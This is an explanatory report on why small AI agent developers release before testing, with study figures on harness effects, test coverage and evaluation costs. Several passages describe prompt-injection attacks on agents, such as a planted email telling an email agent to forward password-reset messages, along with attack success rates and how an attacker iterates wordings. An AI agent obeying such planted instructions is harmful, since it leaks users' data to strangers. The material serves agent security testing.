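# Why small AI agent developers release before testing, and whether competition makes it worse

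## Small agent builders and the decision to release

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions, such as running commands, sending email or browsing the web. The general-purpose model underneath, known as a foundation model, costs a great deal to train, but anyone can rent one and pay per request. Agents therefore come from people working alone as well as from the largest technology companies. A small builder is a person or small team that makes an agent on someone else's model, without a testing staff, a budget for simulated attacks or a large user base to learn from. Such a builder can go from idea to public release in days. Long before agents existed, economists were asking whether developers of ordinary software test enough before release, and what stops them if they don't.

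In an invented case, two friends have built an agent that reads a user's inbox, drafts replies, sends the routine ones itself and moves meetings when they clash. Forty people use a trial version. A small early investment pays the bills and will run out in four months, a period known as the team's runway. Several other products do much the same job. The agent seems to work. The team can open it to the public on Monday, or first spend three weeks, about a sixth of the runway, trying to break it.

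### What the team builds and what it rents

The team rents its model, as most do. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the developers of 86 agents already in use or on trial and found that 70% relied on writing instructions for an off-the-shelf model without retraining it. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 17 used closed models from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI.

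The two friends wrote the harness themselves. This is the ordinary code around the model that gives it tools, memory and permissions and carries out the actions it selects. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, summarizes this as agent = model + harness. When an email arrives, the harness gathers the message, some earlier correspondence, the user's preferences and the team's standing instructions (the prompt), and sends them to the model. The model may respond with a request to use a tool, for example to send a reply. The harness checks whether the agent has permission, sends the reply and reports the result back to the model. This cycle repeats until the task is finished.

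A harness can be very simple. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) treats as indispensable only this loop and some way of choosing what goes into the model's limited view. A component that checks whether the task really got done, or one that keeps an auditable record, is optional. A demonstration runs well without either, which is one reason a convincing demonstration can come so early.

The team also uses extensions, which give an agent new tools or instructions. Some are "skills", or files of instructions. Others are servers that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside tools. A stranger wrote the MCP server that connects the team's agent to a video-meeting service.

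People define "agent" differently. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 leading products, required four things: autonomy, the pursuit of complex goals (in practice, at least three tool uses in a row without step-by-step instructions), the power to change something in the world, and enough generality to adapt to new tasks. The email agent clearly has the first three, but its generality is debatable.

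### Why a well-tested model does not make a tested agent

Several measurements from 2026 found that a model can be less safe inside an agent than on its own. The two friends might miss this risk and assume that their agent is safe because the large model companies test their models heavily before release. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) compared models alone with the same models inside agents built for scientific work. Under an automated attack that adapts its wording, GPT-5.5 alone complied with 2% of harmful requests. Inside an agent harness, it complied with 38% to 60%, depending on the harness.

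For an email agent the greater worry is prompt injection: text in a web page, file or message that an agent reads and wrongly treats as an instruction. Bai, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessRisk*, wrote 128 cases, each pairing an innocent task with a hostile instruction planted in something the agent would handle along the way. They ran every case three times in a sealed environment, on three open-source agent harnesses. Four of their models went through all three, and these are the percentages of runs in which the attack succeeded:

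| Model | Nanobot | Hermes | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 12.6 | 23.8 | 54.7 |
| MiniMax M3 | 26.8 | 14.8 | 31.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 37.3 | 65.4 | 54.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 55.2 | 65.6 | 80.9 |

GLM-5.2 is the safest of the four models on Nanobot, but on OpenClaw it fails more than four times as often and does no better than DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A builder who relied on somebody else's safety ranking could easily pick the wrong model.

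The model still matters, though. Kimi K2.6 comes last in every column. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, found two models that passed 97.2% of ordinary tasks under the same harness and yet differed by 39 percentage points in how often attacks succeeded. And the harness effect is sometimes modest: in *ClawSafety* (2026), moving Claude Sonnet 4.6 from OpenClaw to Nanobot raised the attack success rate only from 40.0% to 48.6%. So a small builder can buy some safety by renting a better model, but cannot know how much without testing the combination. Better models may not make this go away, since *V³AST-Bench* found that the safety of stronger models depended more on the harness than that of weaker ones. (All these rates come from attacks that researchers designed. They show how easily an agent gives way, and nothing about how often anyone attacks it.)

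Staufer and colleagues studied 30 agents and found that nearly all ran on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families. Only four had a system card, a developer's report on safety tests, that covered the agent itself. The researchers warn that documents about the model alone may falsely reassure buyers and regulators.

Test results also become outdated when the underlying model changes. Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed keep old models running alongside new ones because an upgrade can break an agent whose prompts and code are tuned to the old model's behavior.

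### Ways to test an agent before release

Textbook software testing starts with single functions, then checks how parts work together, then the whole system, and finally whether the system does what the customer wanted. *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* (Wang, Xu et al., 2025) applies the same sequence to agents but warns that an agent's behaviour can be unpredictable. A small builder has four practical options.

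The harness is ordinary software, and much of it should give the same output for the same input every time. A short automated test can confirm that a 3 p.m. meeting in London is scheduled for 10 a.m. in New York, or that the code refuses to send anything when a user has switched sending off. These tests are quick and repeatable, but they don't check the model's judgment. Even if the sending function works correctly, the model can still choose the wrong recipient for a salary spreadsheet.

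An evaluation runs the agent on a set of tasks and scores what it does. The team might build fifty sample inboxes, write down what a good assistant would do with each, and count how often the agent does the same. This should catch mistakes such as picking the wrong Sarah, as well as model upgrades that make the agent worse. Because the same model can act differently on the same input, running each task only once gives weak evidence. An evaluation also finds only the kinds of failure its author thought to include, and a high score on ordinary tasks isn't evidence that the agent is secure. Bai and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, running on OpenClaw, completed the user's task in 93% of runs and the attacker's task in 76%.

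**Red-teaming** means having people or programs try to make the system fail or misbehave. For the email agent, an obvious test is to send a message asking it to forward every password-reset email to an outside address. *ClawSafety* suggests this is a realistic attack, since hostile instructions sent by email succeeded 60.5% of the time on OpenClaw across the models it tested. Red-teaming looks for vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker can use, and it is the only one of the four methods that involves an adversary. It can prove that a vulnerability exists, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that the system is safe, especially when the testers also wrote the code.

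**Releasing to a few users first** exposes an agent to things no builder imagines, such as a user who keeps two calendars in two languages. The practitioners that Pan and colleagues interviewed often start with their own colleagues, where mistakes do less harm and somebody is watching. A two-person company has almost no colleagues to test with, so it has to rely on its 40 trial users. They will find the common annoyances but will probably miss a fault that affects one user in 200. If users are independent, the chance that none of the 40 encounters it is 0.995 to the power 40, or about 82%. Trial users are also friendly, so a month of contented use is almost no evidence of what the agent will do when a hostile email arrives.

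After release, the team can try to fix any remaining flaws with a patch, a change to the software. A patch can correct the time-zone code for everybody by the evening, but it can't recall an email the agent has already sent. If that email gave a user's client list to a stranger, much of the damage falls on the clients, who never chose the product. Economists call this a negative externality, a harm that falls on people other than those whose decision caused it.

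### Three kinds of small builder

The two friends are a *funded startup*. They run on investors' money and must show growth before it runs out if they want to raise more. They could pay for some testing, but every week spent on it leaves them less time to show that growth. Founding teams of two are common. Carta keeps ownership records for startups, and its *Dynamic duos* reports that two-person teams made up about 36% of the new companies in those records in 2025.

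A *solo seller* has customers but usually no investors. Carta's *Founder Ownership Report 2026* (2026) puts single founders at about 36% of new startups in 2025, up from 31% a year earlier. In Carta's *Solo Founders Report 2025* (2025), solo-led companies made up 30% of the startups founded in 2024 but received only 14.7% of the cash that investors put into priced share sales that year. Many solo sellers are missing from figures like these because they sell subscriptions alongside a day job and issue no shares. They have no runway that forces them to release by a given date, but they are short of time, and red-teaming takes up evenings they could use to add features or answer customers.

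The *unpaid open-source author* publishes code for anyone to use and charges nothing, so a delay loses no sales. Testing still takes up evenings, and the author personally pays the model fees for an evaluation. If the project becomes popular, the author also becomes its maintainer, who reviews other people's changes and repairs faults, often still unpaid. The usual rewards are attention and reputation, which can also make an author hurry.

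People move between these groups. A weekend project can gain users, then a paid version, then investors, and it may still run on code written when nobody expected strangers to trust it with their email.

### How many there are

No one has a full count of small agent builders. The available counts cover related things, and most exclude the smallest projects by design.

Staufer and colleagues began with 95 candidate agents and kept 30. They included only agents that had attracted wide public interest, such as 20,000 stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub, or whose developer was worth at least $1 billion or belonged to a recognised group of leading AI companies. They also mention a separate directory of more than 600 agent products. Wang and colleagues collected 1,575 agent projects on GitHub that were active at some point between 2022 and July 2025, and dropped any with ten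 stars or fewer. They also report more than 100 open-source frameworks, which are toolkits that supply much of a harness ready-made.

Extensions are far more numerous. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, counted 24,135 servers in the official MCP registry on 22 August 2026, up 46% from 16,548 on 14 July. But many are not working products. Afsar tried a random sample of 400 servers of the kind that runs on a user's own machine, once each, and 37.5% did not start. Another 13.3% needed credentials. Of the tools offered by the servers that did run, 58.8% lacked the optional labels that show an agent whether a tool only reads data or can also destroy it.

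Researchers studying serious software reasonably filter out personal, experimental and abandoned projects. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026) used filters meant to do this, which removed 1,301 repositories and left 473. As a result, the least is known about the builders most relevant here, and published figures probably make their work look better than it is. In Afsar's study, 66.7% of a small hand-picked set of servers started, compared with 48.8% of a random sample, which gives a rough measure of this bias.

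The number of builders is very likely rising, because building has become much easier. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) found that a large proportion of the new projects in its sample were produced almost entirely by coding agents. Constantin (2026) reported in *GitHub Universe* that by October 2026 agents were starting 40% of pull requests (proposed changes to code) on GitHub. Setting up a company is also quick. Stripe's *Solo founding is at an all-time high* advertises a service that lets one person set up a company and take payments within two business days. According to Wink (2026), in *As more Americans start businesses, fewer are building companies*, American solo business filings have doubled since 2019 while the number of full-time owners has stayed flat. This suggests that many of the new businesses are side projects, though the figures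 cover every trade, not just software.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

Complaints about untested agents tend to run three claims together:

1. Small builders test little before they release.
2. Lack of money is the cause.
3. Competition is the cause.

The first claim is a matter of counting, and it could be true even if both explanations are false. Changing one thing at a time in the invented case helps separate the two explanations. If the two friends had another year of runway but spent it on features and still released on Monday, shortage of money was not what held testing back. If they had the same runway but no rivals, they might take the three weeks, or they might still release on Monday because their investors still want growth, because customers can't tell a tested agent from an untested one, or because they expect to patch whatever goes wrong.

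Comparing the three kinds of builder gives a rough test of how far competition and lack of money explain releasing before testing. Unpaid authors have no sales to lose to a rival, so if they test as little as funded startups do, competition for customers cannot be the whole explanation. If startups with several million dollars test no more than builders with no money, lack of money becomes a weaker explanation. The comparison is imperfect because an unpaid author may be competing for attention, and a funded startup may have committed its money elsewhere.

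## What agent projects test before release

Open-source projects usually publish their tests along with their code, so anyone can count them. In 2025 and 2026, three research teams counted the tests in AI agent projects, and others surveyed or interviewed the people who build agents. The samples lean toward popular projects with several contributors, so the results probably overstate how much the typical small developer tests.

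A researcher who downloads a project sees the tests it has that day, which may be a year after strangers started using it. Projects tend to gain tests as users report bugs, so test counts are better evidence of what developers eventually test than of what they had tested by their first release.

### Which parts get tested

Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks*, studied which parts of an agent developers test. They searched GitHub in June 2025 and selected 39 Python frameworks with at least 1,000 stars each, plus 439 applications that use those frameworks. Together the projects had about 127,000 test functions, which are short pieces of code that each run some part of the program and check the result. The researchers sorted a random sample of 759 test functions by hand, according to the part of the agent each one tested.

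Tools, parsers, databases and similar resources received the most tests, with 29.7% of those in frameworks and 39.2% in applications. Together with workflows, outputs and logs, and limits such as timeouts and access checks, they account for 65% of tests in frameworks and 75.6% in applications, which the paper's abstract gives as over 70%. Nearly all of this is ordinary, predictable code. The part in which the model interprets the goal and decides what to do received 4.8% of tests in frameworks and 5.0% in applications, and prompts received about 1%. In older machine-learning software, developers typically devote 24% to 30% of their testing to the model.

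An email agent tested in these proportions would have many tests for its time-zone code but very few for whether the model picks the right Sarah. The team would have almost no way to tell if a reworded prompt had made the agent worse.

A decent reason for this pattern is that a test that calls a model can fail at random. DeepEval, one of the tools for handling this randomness, has a second model grade the agent's answer against written criteria. Hasan and colleagues found DeepEval in 1.1% of the application tests and in none of the framework tests.

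The share of test functions is a crude measure of effort, because a function that runs a 500-task evaluation counts the same as one that checks a date format. Some builders also keep their evaluations in separate scripts or on a hosted service, where a search for Python files with names that start with "test_" won't find them. The 5% figure shows where routine testing goes, but it is weaker evidence that nobody checks the model.

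For small builders, the study's filters are more informative than its headline result. The researchers started with 7,074 distinct applications. Requiring at least two contributors removed 5,117 of them (72%), so the study excludes people working alone. Filters for age and regular activity left 1,144 projects, of which 705 (62%) were then removed for having fewer than two test files. Most of the active agent projects with two or more contributors therefore had one recognizable test file or none. Some of them surely name their tests differently, and some are experiments that nobody uses. Still, this is the closest thing available to a count of small projects that barely test, although the study uses it only to select its sample.

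The percentages for applications also depend heavily on a few big projects. Ten of the 439 applications contained about 70% of all the test functions, and the researchers sampled in proportion, so roughly 70% of the application tests they read came from those ten.

### Ordinary tests are common and attack tests are rare

Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, set a lower bar for popularity. They took 157 open-source agents with at least 100 stars as of May 2026. For each one, reviewers went through the code, documentation, settings and tests, and recorded which kinds of testing they could see:

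| Kind of testing | Projects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional software tests | 137 | 87.3% |
| Tests of security or safety rules | 95 | 60.5% |
| Evaluations, benchmarks or red-team-like exercises | 78 | 49.7% |
| Prompt-injection or similar adversarial tests | 8 | 5.1% |

The drop from 60.5% to 5.1% matters most here because the two kinds of test catch different failures. A security-rule test checks that the code blocks a forbidden action. Browser Use, an agent that operates a web browser, has tests confirming that a forbidden website stays blocked and that its code removes password fields from a page before passing it to the model. For the email agent, the equivalent test would confirm that nothing is sent when the user has switched sending off. A prompt-injection test would leave sending on and plant a hostile message, such as the password-reset request described earlier. Because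 the agent is supposed to send email, no rule would block it from doing so, and the result would depend on whether the model followed the instructions in the message.

The developers in this sample clearly knew that agents can do damage. In 148 projects the agent could run commands on the user's computer, and 137 of those had an approval or authorization control. About 70% had some way of isolating the commands from the rest of the machine. But developers rarely tested their controls against attacks. The reviewers traced a path from untrusted text, such as a web page, to a consequential action in 45 projects, and only one of those had an adversarial test.

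These counts show only whether a project has at least one file of a given kind of test. The reviewers did not check whether the tests work. Dai and colleagues used AI to help find the relevant files and report no measure of how often reviewers agreed, so they may have missed some. Even if they overlooked as many adversarial tests as they found, the share would be only about 10%. Private testing is a bigger gap, because a developer who spends a weekend sending hostile emails to the agent and fixing what goes wrong may leave no trace in the repository.

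### How much of the harness the tests reach

A project can have tests but not enough of them. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) ran the developers' own tests on ten open-source agents with at least 10,000 stars each and applied two standard measures.

**Line coverage** is the percentage of lines of code that run at least once during the tests. It's easy to compute but also easy to satisfy, since a line counts even if no test checks its result. Suppose the email agent's harness refuses to send any message to more than ten people. A test that sends a message to three people runs the line containing that rule, so the line counts as covered even though the test never triggers the refusal.

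**The mutation score** measures how well tests detect mistakes in code. A program plants small errors in the code, one at a time, and reruns the tests after each. The score is the percentage of these errors that make at least one test fail. For example, if the program changed "more than ten recipients" to "more than a hundred", a test with three recipients would still pass, but a test with eleven would fail.

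Xiong and colleagues focused on the part of the harness that handles the model's output. In the email agent, this would include the code that reads the model's request to send a reply, checks permission and passes the request to the sending tool. Such output-handling code made up an average of 22% of the lines in the ten agents. Tests covered 44% of it and caught 33.6% of the planted errors. Roughly 38% of the errors were in code that no test ran, and another 26% were in code that the tests ran without detecting them.

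The averages hide an enormous spread:

| Agent | Language | Stars (thousands) | Lines covered (%) | Mutation score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Code | TypeScript/JavaScript | 11.2 | 92.8 | 70.9 |
| Roo Code | TypeScript/JavaScript | 24.3 | 68.1 | 60.9 |
| OpenClaw | TypeScript/JavaScript | 386.4 | 56.7 | 53.2 |
| OpenHands | Python/TypeScript | 84.1 | 54.9 | 41.7 |
| Aider | Python | 48.2 | 53.9 | 35.1 |
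| SWE-agent | Python | 20.1 | 44.8 | 24.1 |
| Browser Use | Python | 109.4 | 28.3 | 25.2 |
| PR-Agent | Python | 12.6 | 27.1 | 16.9 |
| GPT Researcher | Python | 29.0 | 10.7 | 4.5 |
| RD-Agent | Python | 14.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |

A project's popularity doesn't reliably indicate how well it is tested. Kimi Code has the fewest stars of the ten projects but the best-tested harness, while Browser Use has the second-most stars and 28% test coverage.

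The researchers also classified by hand 700 decision points in this code, places where the program chooses between two paths based on the model's output. Half of these points never ran in any test. Tests had tried every outcome for 38% of the decisions in code that handles tool requests, the highest share, compared with 18% in error recovery and 14% in code that coordinates the agent's steps. So tests are more likely to cover the case where everything goes to plan. If the email service times out halfway through sending, the code that decides whether to send again is probably untested, and a client may get the same message twice.

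Kimi Code's developers did better partly because they wrote reusable test tools that make each new test quick to write: fake models that return scripted responses, fake servers, and helper functions that build a valid model reply in one line. OpenClaw's tests also use plenty of fakes, but its developers have to put them together again for each new situation. The difference comes from engineering habit as well as money, and a small team could copy Kimi Code's approach.

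Low coverage leaves faults undetected. Xiong and colleagues built a test generator that found 88 previously unknown bugs in agents from this list. But even high coverage doesn't prove that an agent is secure, because a well-tested harness will still carry out a bad decision by the model. OpenClaw, for example, has above-average coverage in the table but did badly when Bai and colleagues attacked it.

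### What builders say they do

Repositories can't show what people check by hand. Between February and May 2025, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 people who build products on existing language models (*Results-Actionability Gap*, 2026). Not all of the products were agents. Two interviewees worked in organizations with fewer than five people, four in organizations of 5 to 50, and the rest in larger ones.

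Twelve of them start with what the paper calls a "vibe check", which means trying the product and seeing how it feels. One of the two from very small organizations, who was making a training chatbot, described the judgments as "entirely subjective and entirely qualitative". The other, who was making a creative writing assistant, ran the same kind of prompt for different characters, logged the results in a huge spreadsheet and gave each a mark out of ten. Her method still relies on one person's judgment, but it is effectively an evaluation, and it required little except her time.

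The researchers defend vibe checks as a necessary adaptation to unpredictable software, and they have a point about quality. A person who reads fifty drafted replies can notice a rude tone that an automatic score might miss, but is unlikely to discover an attack they haven't thought of.

Participants repeatedly cited time and money as constraints. Experts who could judge the output were expensive to recruit, and colleagues found the work boring. A designer of in-car voice systems said that early in a project, user studies matter only to the extent that they help it win more internal funding. But the bluntest accounts of skipped testing came from large organizations. A participant at one with more than 500 staff spoke of teams that "launch without evaluating". Another, at an organization of that size, said that when evaluators report a problem late and have no solution, the response is "We're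 pushing it live and we'll deal with it later."

Seventeen of the 19 participants had trouble turning results into improvements. A low score doesn't show whether the prompt, the model or the search through stored documents is at fault, and one participant said nobody would answer when asked whether a bad score would lead the company to withdraw the product. This gives builders a reason, largely unrelated to money, to skip testing. A larger budget would pay for more tests, but the team would still have to work out which part to fix. The sample was small and recruited through professional networks, social media and conferences, so it can't establish how common these problems are, though it does show that they occur in organizations of every size.

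Pan and colleagues also asked about evaluation in their survey, but only 31 of the 86 developers answered that question. Of those, 74% relied on people to check the agent's output, 52% used a second model as a judge and 42% used fixed rules. Respondents could choose several methods. With so few answers, the 74% could easily be off by 15 points either way.

In the 20 detailed case studies, 15 teams had no benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with expected answers to rerun after each change). They relied on user feedback, monitoring the agent in use, and giving different versions to different users and comparing the results, all of which require users. The two friends with 40 trial users can collect complaints but cannot reliably compare two versions.

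Interviewees told Pan and colleagues that they currently put quality and correctness before security. They mostly secured their agents by restricting what the agents could do. Some agents could read data but not change it, and others proposed an action and waited for an expert to approve it. In the survey, 68% of agents took at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and about half mainly served the company's own employees. Restricting an agent is a substitute for testing it. If the email agent only drafted replies and left the user to press "send", a hostile message could do much less harm. But the team is selling an agent that sends routine replies by itself, so this restriction would remove the main feature.

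The sample consists of agents that reached real use, found mostly through professional networks, a course and industry events. It probably provides little evidence about agents that one person released over a weekend.

### Do large developers test more?

Public safety reports suggest that small developers release agents before testing them. Staufer and colleagues looked for evidence of safety testing on 30 prominent agents and found no internal safety results for 25 of them and no information about outside testing for 23. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft reported most fully, and Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety categories.

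However, this comparison is among very large developers, and few small ones could meet the index's entry conditions. Many of the developers with little safety information are rich, so a shortage of money is a poor explanation for their gaps. Agents for business workflows, a category that includes products from Salesforce and HubSpot, had no information in 66% of the safety categories, compared with 44% for chat assistants.

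Companies may also test more than they disclose. HubSpot had an outside firm try to break into its agent product, but published neither the methods nor the findings. Moonshot AI tied for last place in the index, with information in one of eight safety categories, yet its Kimi Code has the best-tested harness in the table above. Harness tests aren't safety evaluations, but Moonshot evidently does more checking than its safety disclosures suggest. Staufer and colleagues gave companies four weeks to correct their entries, and only four of the 30 gave a substantive reply.

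The previous year's index, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), had a broader sample. It covered 67 systems available by the end of 2024, with no minimum number of stars or company value. Academic groups had made 18 of them. Only five of the 67 (7.5%) had published internal safety evaluations and six (9%) had published external ones, while 13 (19.4%) had a public safety policy. Most of the systems with formal, published testing came from a few large companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

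The share with internal safety results was 7.5% in the broader sample and 17% (five of 30) in the narrower one. This gap could mean that smaller developers test less, or that they test as much but publish less, since a two-person team has little reason to write a formal safety report. The gap could also come from differences in the samples' selection rules and years, and neither paper breaks its results down by staff or budget.

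Test coverage figures don't depend on what developers disclose, because Xiong and colleagues ran the tests themselves. On this measure, the advantage of size mostly disappears. RD-Agent comes from Microsoft, one of the richest companies in the world, and its tests cover about 5% of the code that handles model output. OpenClaw started as one person's project, and its tests cover about 57% of that code.

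Two agents are too few to support much more than that. RD-Agent, which automates research on data and models, is a large company's research project, and the company may not hold it to the standards of its commercial products. The version of OpenClaw in the study dates from March 2026, when it already had a huge following, so it may have tests largely because it succeeded. With only ten agents, almost any grouping can produce a striking difference. For example, the three agents written only in TypeScript or JavaScript average 73% coverage and the other seven average 32%, but this doesn't show that TypeScript makes developers careful.

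Hasan and colleagues found that the ten most popular frameworks used much the same kinds of test as the rest. The only clear difference was in checks that a program had called a stand-in component correctly, which appeared in 22.9% of tests in the top ten and 9.1% elsewhere. However, this comparison is by popularity and covers the mix of tests rather than the amount.

Large companies can pay for more help with testing, but interviews suggest that this doesn't always let them judge an agent's work. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people who build agents for software engineering, 15 of them at big technology companies and one at a startup. Some had help that a two-person team would struggle to afford. One described a research team that helped product groups build their benchmarks, and another had a data-science team that ran evaluations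 after every deployment. Yet 18 of the 20 said they lacked a reliable way to tell whether an agent's work was good. One interviewee said, "For efficiency, we run with our eyes closed," and some teams resisted safeguards that might hold back performance.

Teams at Microsoft have struggled with testing too. Van der Maden and colleagues cite an earlier study of these teams, based on 26 interviews and 332 survey responses. It found that teams spent 76.6% of their testing effort on manual work and that only 36.3% had proper evaluation mechanisms.

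On this evidence, a developer's size predicts fairly well whether it publishes safety results and employs specialists to produce them, but much less well how well it tests its harness. Dai and colleagues found that, among open-source agents with 100 stars or more, so few projects test for attacks that there is little variation for size to explain.

### What a proper comparison would need

A fair study would start with every agent released in some period, including solo projects, closed products and agents with no tests. Each filter in the studies above removes small builders, and requiring test files removes the projects that test least. A study should keep those projects in the sample and count them as having no tests.

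Researchers would have to record team size and money separately. Two friends with $3 million are a small team with a large budget, while a researcher at a big company may be working on an agent with no budget. Researchers can't distinguish these cases using stars and contributor counts, which the existing studies rely on. It would be more useful to record how many people worked on the agent, how many were paid, and how many months of funding remained on the day of release.

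Public repositories normally keep their full history, so researchers could retrieve the code as it stood at the first release and run whatever tests existed then. None of the three repository studies did this. For closed products, researchers would have to ask developers in confidence how many hours and how much money they spent on testing, and check the answers against test logs or invoices where possible. They should also run one standard set of attacks against every agent, because a team can write many tests and still release an unsafe agent.

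A comparison of small and large developers would have to use similar products of similar age. An agent that can run any command on a computer needs more testing than one that suggests meeting times, and older projects have had longer to accumulate tests. The sample would also have to be fairly large. If 5% of small developers and 15% of large ones test for prompt injection, a study would need about 140 developers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Dai and colleagues found such tests in eight of 157 projects, which is too few to compare by developer size.

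Even then, a difference between rich and poor teams would not prove that money caused it, since investors may prefer founders who were already careful. An experiment would be more convincing. A foundation or a model company could offer free red-teaming to a random half of the small teams about to release an agent, starting at once and taking three weeks. If most teams accepted and delayed their release, a lack of money had probably kept them from testing. If they declined and released on schedule, the obstacle was something that free testing doesn't remove, such as what they would lose by waiting.

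## What testing costs a product with few users

Testing an agent costs about the same whether 40 people use it or 4 million, so a builder with few users pays far more per user for the same evidence. The total cost depends mostly on how rare a failure the builder wants to rule out.

### How many clean trials it takes

Suppose the email agent does something seriously wrong, such as writing to the wrong person, in a fraction p of its tasks. The chance that it gets one task right is 1 − p. If tasks are independent of each other, the chance that it gets n right in a row is (1 − p)^n. The team runs n trials and sees no failure. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with this result, set the chance of a clean run at 5%:

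(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is very nearly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost the same as −p. So np ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, a team that runs n trials without a failure can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing a rate below 1 in 100 therefore takes about 300 trials without a failure, and a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces the rule to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

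Small tests therefore prove very little. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), which considers when an agent can be trusted to act without approval, points out that ten clean trials can't distinguish an agent that never fails from one that fails a quarter of the time. Low failure rates also add up over many actions. An agent that fails once in 200 actions will fail five times on average in 1,000 actions, and has a 99.3% chance of failing at least once.

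An agent's failure rate must be well below 1 in 1,000 for it to have a good chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. An agent that fails once in 1,000 trials would pass this test only 5% of the time, and one that fails once in 10,000 would still not pass about 26% of the time. After a single failure, the team would need about 4,700 trials in total, with no second failure, to support the same claim. If it fixes the fault instead, the earlier results describe only the old version.

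### What 3,000 trials cost

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran agents built on nine models through nine sets of tasks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, an average of $1.84 each. At that price, 3,000 trials cost about $5,500, which is $138 per user for a product with 40 users and about a seventh of a cent per user for one with 4 million. If the two friends charged $20 a month, they would need nearly seven months of revenue from their 40 users to pay for one round of tests.

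The average covers very different kinds of work. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, reports the median cost per task for several of the same benchmarks, from which the cost of 3,000 trials follows:

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Median cost per task | 3,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| USACO | Competitive programming | $0.18 | $540 |
| TAU-bench Airline | Airline customer service | $0.44 | $1,320 |
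| GAIA | Questions that need web research | $0.85 | $2,550 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real software | $3.26 | $9,780 |

Customer service is probably the closest match to the email agent, because both involve reading a message, looking things up and acting. The team's bill might then be closer to $1,300 than $5,500, but it depends heavily on the model. A single airline task cost from $0.01 to $3.61.

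Prices from 2026 are similar for the strongest models. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports June costs for running the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified once: $715 with Claude 5, $760 with GPT-5.5 and $935 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, or $1.43 to $1.87 per task. On GAIA's 165 tasks, costs varied much more between models, from $122 with GPT-5.5 to $1,305 with Claude 5.

Published costs are sometimes badly wrong. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (Srinivasan and Menzies, 2026) recalculated the leaderboard's costs from its logs and found one run listed at $489.29, 11.7 times its recalculated cost of $41.76. The logs appear to double-count cached text, which the provider has already processed and usually bills at a discount. Most listed costs were about right (the median ratio of listed to recalculated cost was 1.00 across 333 runs), but roughly one in twenty was at least five times too high, partly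 because model prices had since fallen. A builder would get a better estimate by running twenty of its own tasks and checking the bill.

These figures also leave out the time people spend reading the results. At two minutes each, checking 3,000 email replies would take 100 hours. A second model can do most of the grading, but somebody has to check the grader and decide what counts as a failure. Kapoor and colleagues note that web benchmarks give zero to both an agent that declines to answer and one that leaks the user's credit card number. When they searched the logs, they found agents that had booked flights with the wrong card. They also found, only after paying for the runs, that an agent harness's built-in examples contained actual test questions, which made its scores worthless.

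A clean test result applies only to the version tested. Shi and colleagues note that a team may run a benchmark dozens of times in one development cycle as it adjusts prompts and code. Twelve rounds of 3,000 trials would cost the two friends about $66,000. Their product can also change without their knowledge, because Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model without notice and keep its name.

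A team would usually check each edit on a much smaller set, such as the fifty sample inboxes. Srinivasan and Menzies show why a team can detect only large changes with a small set. Suppose two versions of an agent give different results on m tasks, and the old version does better on all of them. If the versions were equally good, the chance of such a one-sided result in either direction would be 2 × (1/2)^m, which falls below 5% only when m is at least six. With fifty inboxes, six is 12% of the set. If a new prompt took the agent from 45 good results to 40, the team couldn't tell whether the prompt had made the agent worse or the drop was bad luck.

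### Why a clean record says little about attacks

The rule of three holds only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. Running fifty inboxes sixty times each gives 3,000 trials but only fifty situations. If one inbox in fifty has a feature that confuses the agent, such as two contacts with the same name, a random set of fifty has about a 36% chance of containing no such inbox, and repeating that set can't reveal the fault. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* raises another problem for builders who count past use as testing. If a person was approving each action and rejecting the bad ones, a clean record partly reflects that person's screening.

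The assumption fails for attackers, who have no reason to choose their wordings at random. If one wording in 10,000 gets the email agent to forward password-reset messages to a stranger, a test with 3,000 randomly worded attacks would miss it 74% of the time. But an attacker can open their own account, have a program try variations until one works, and then send that one to every user, so the agent's failure rate on the attacker's messages would be close to 100%.

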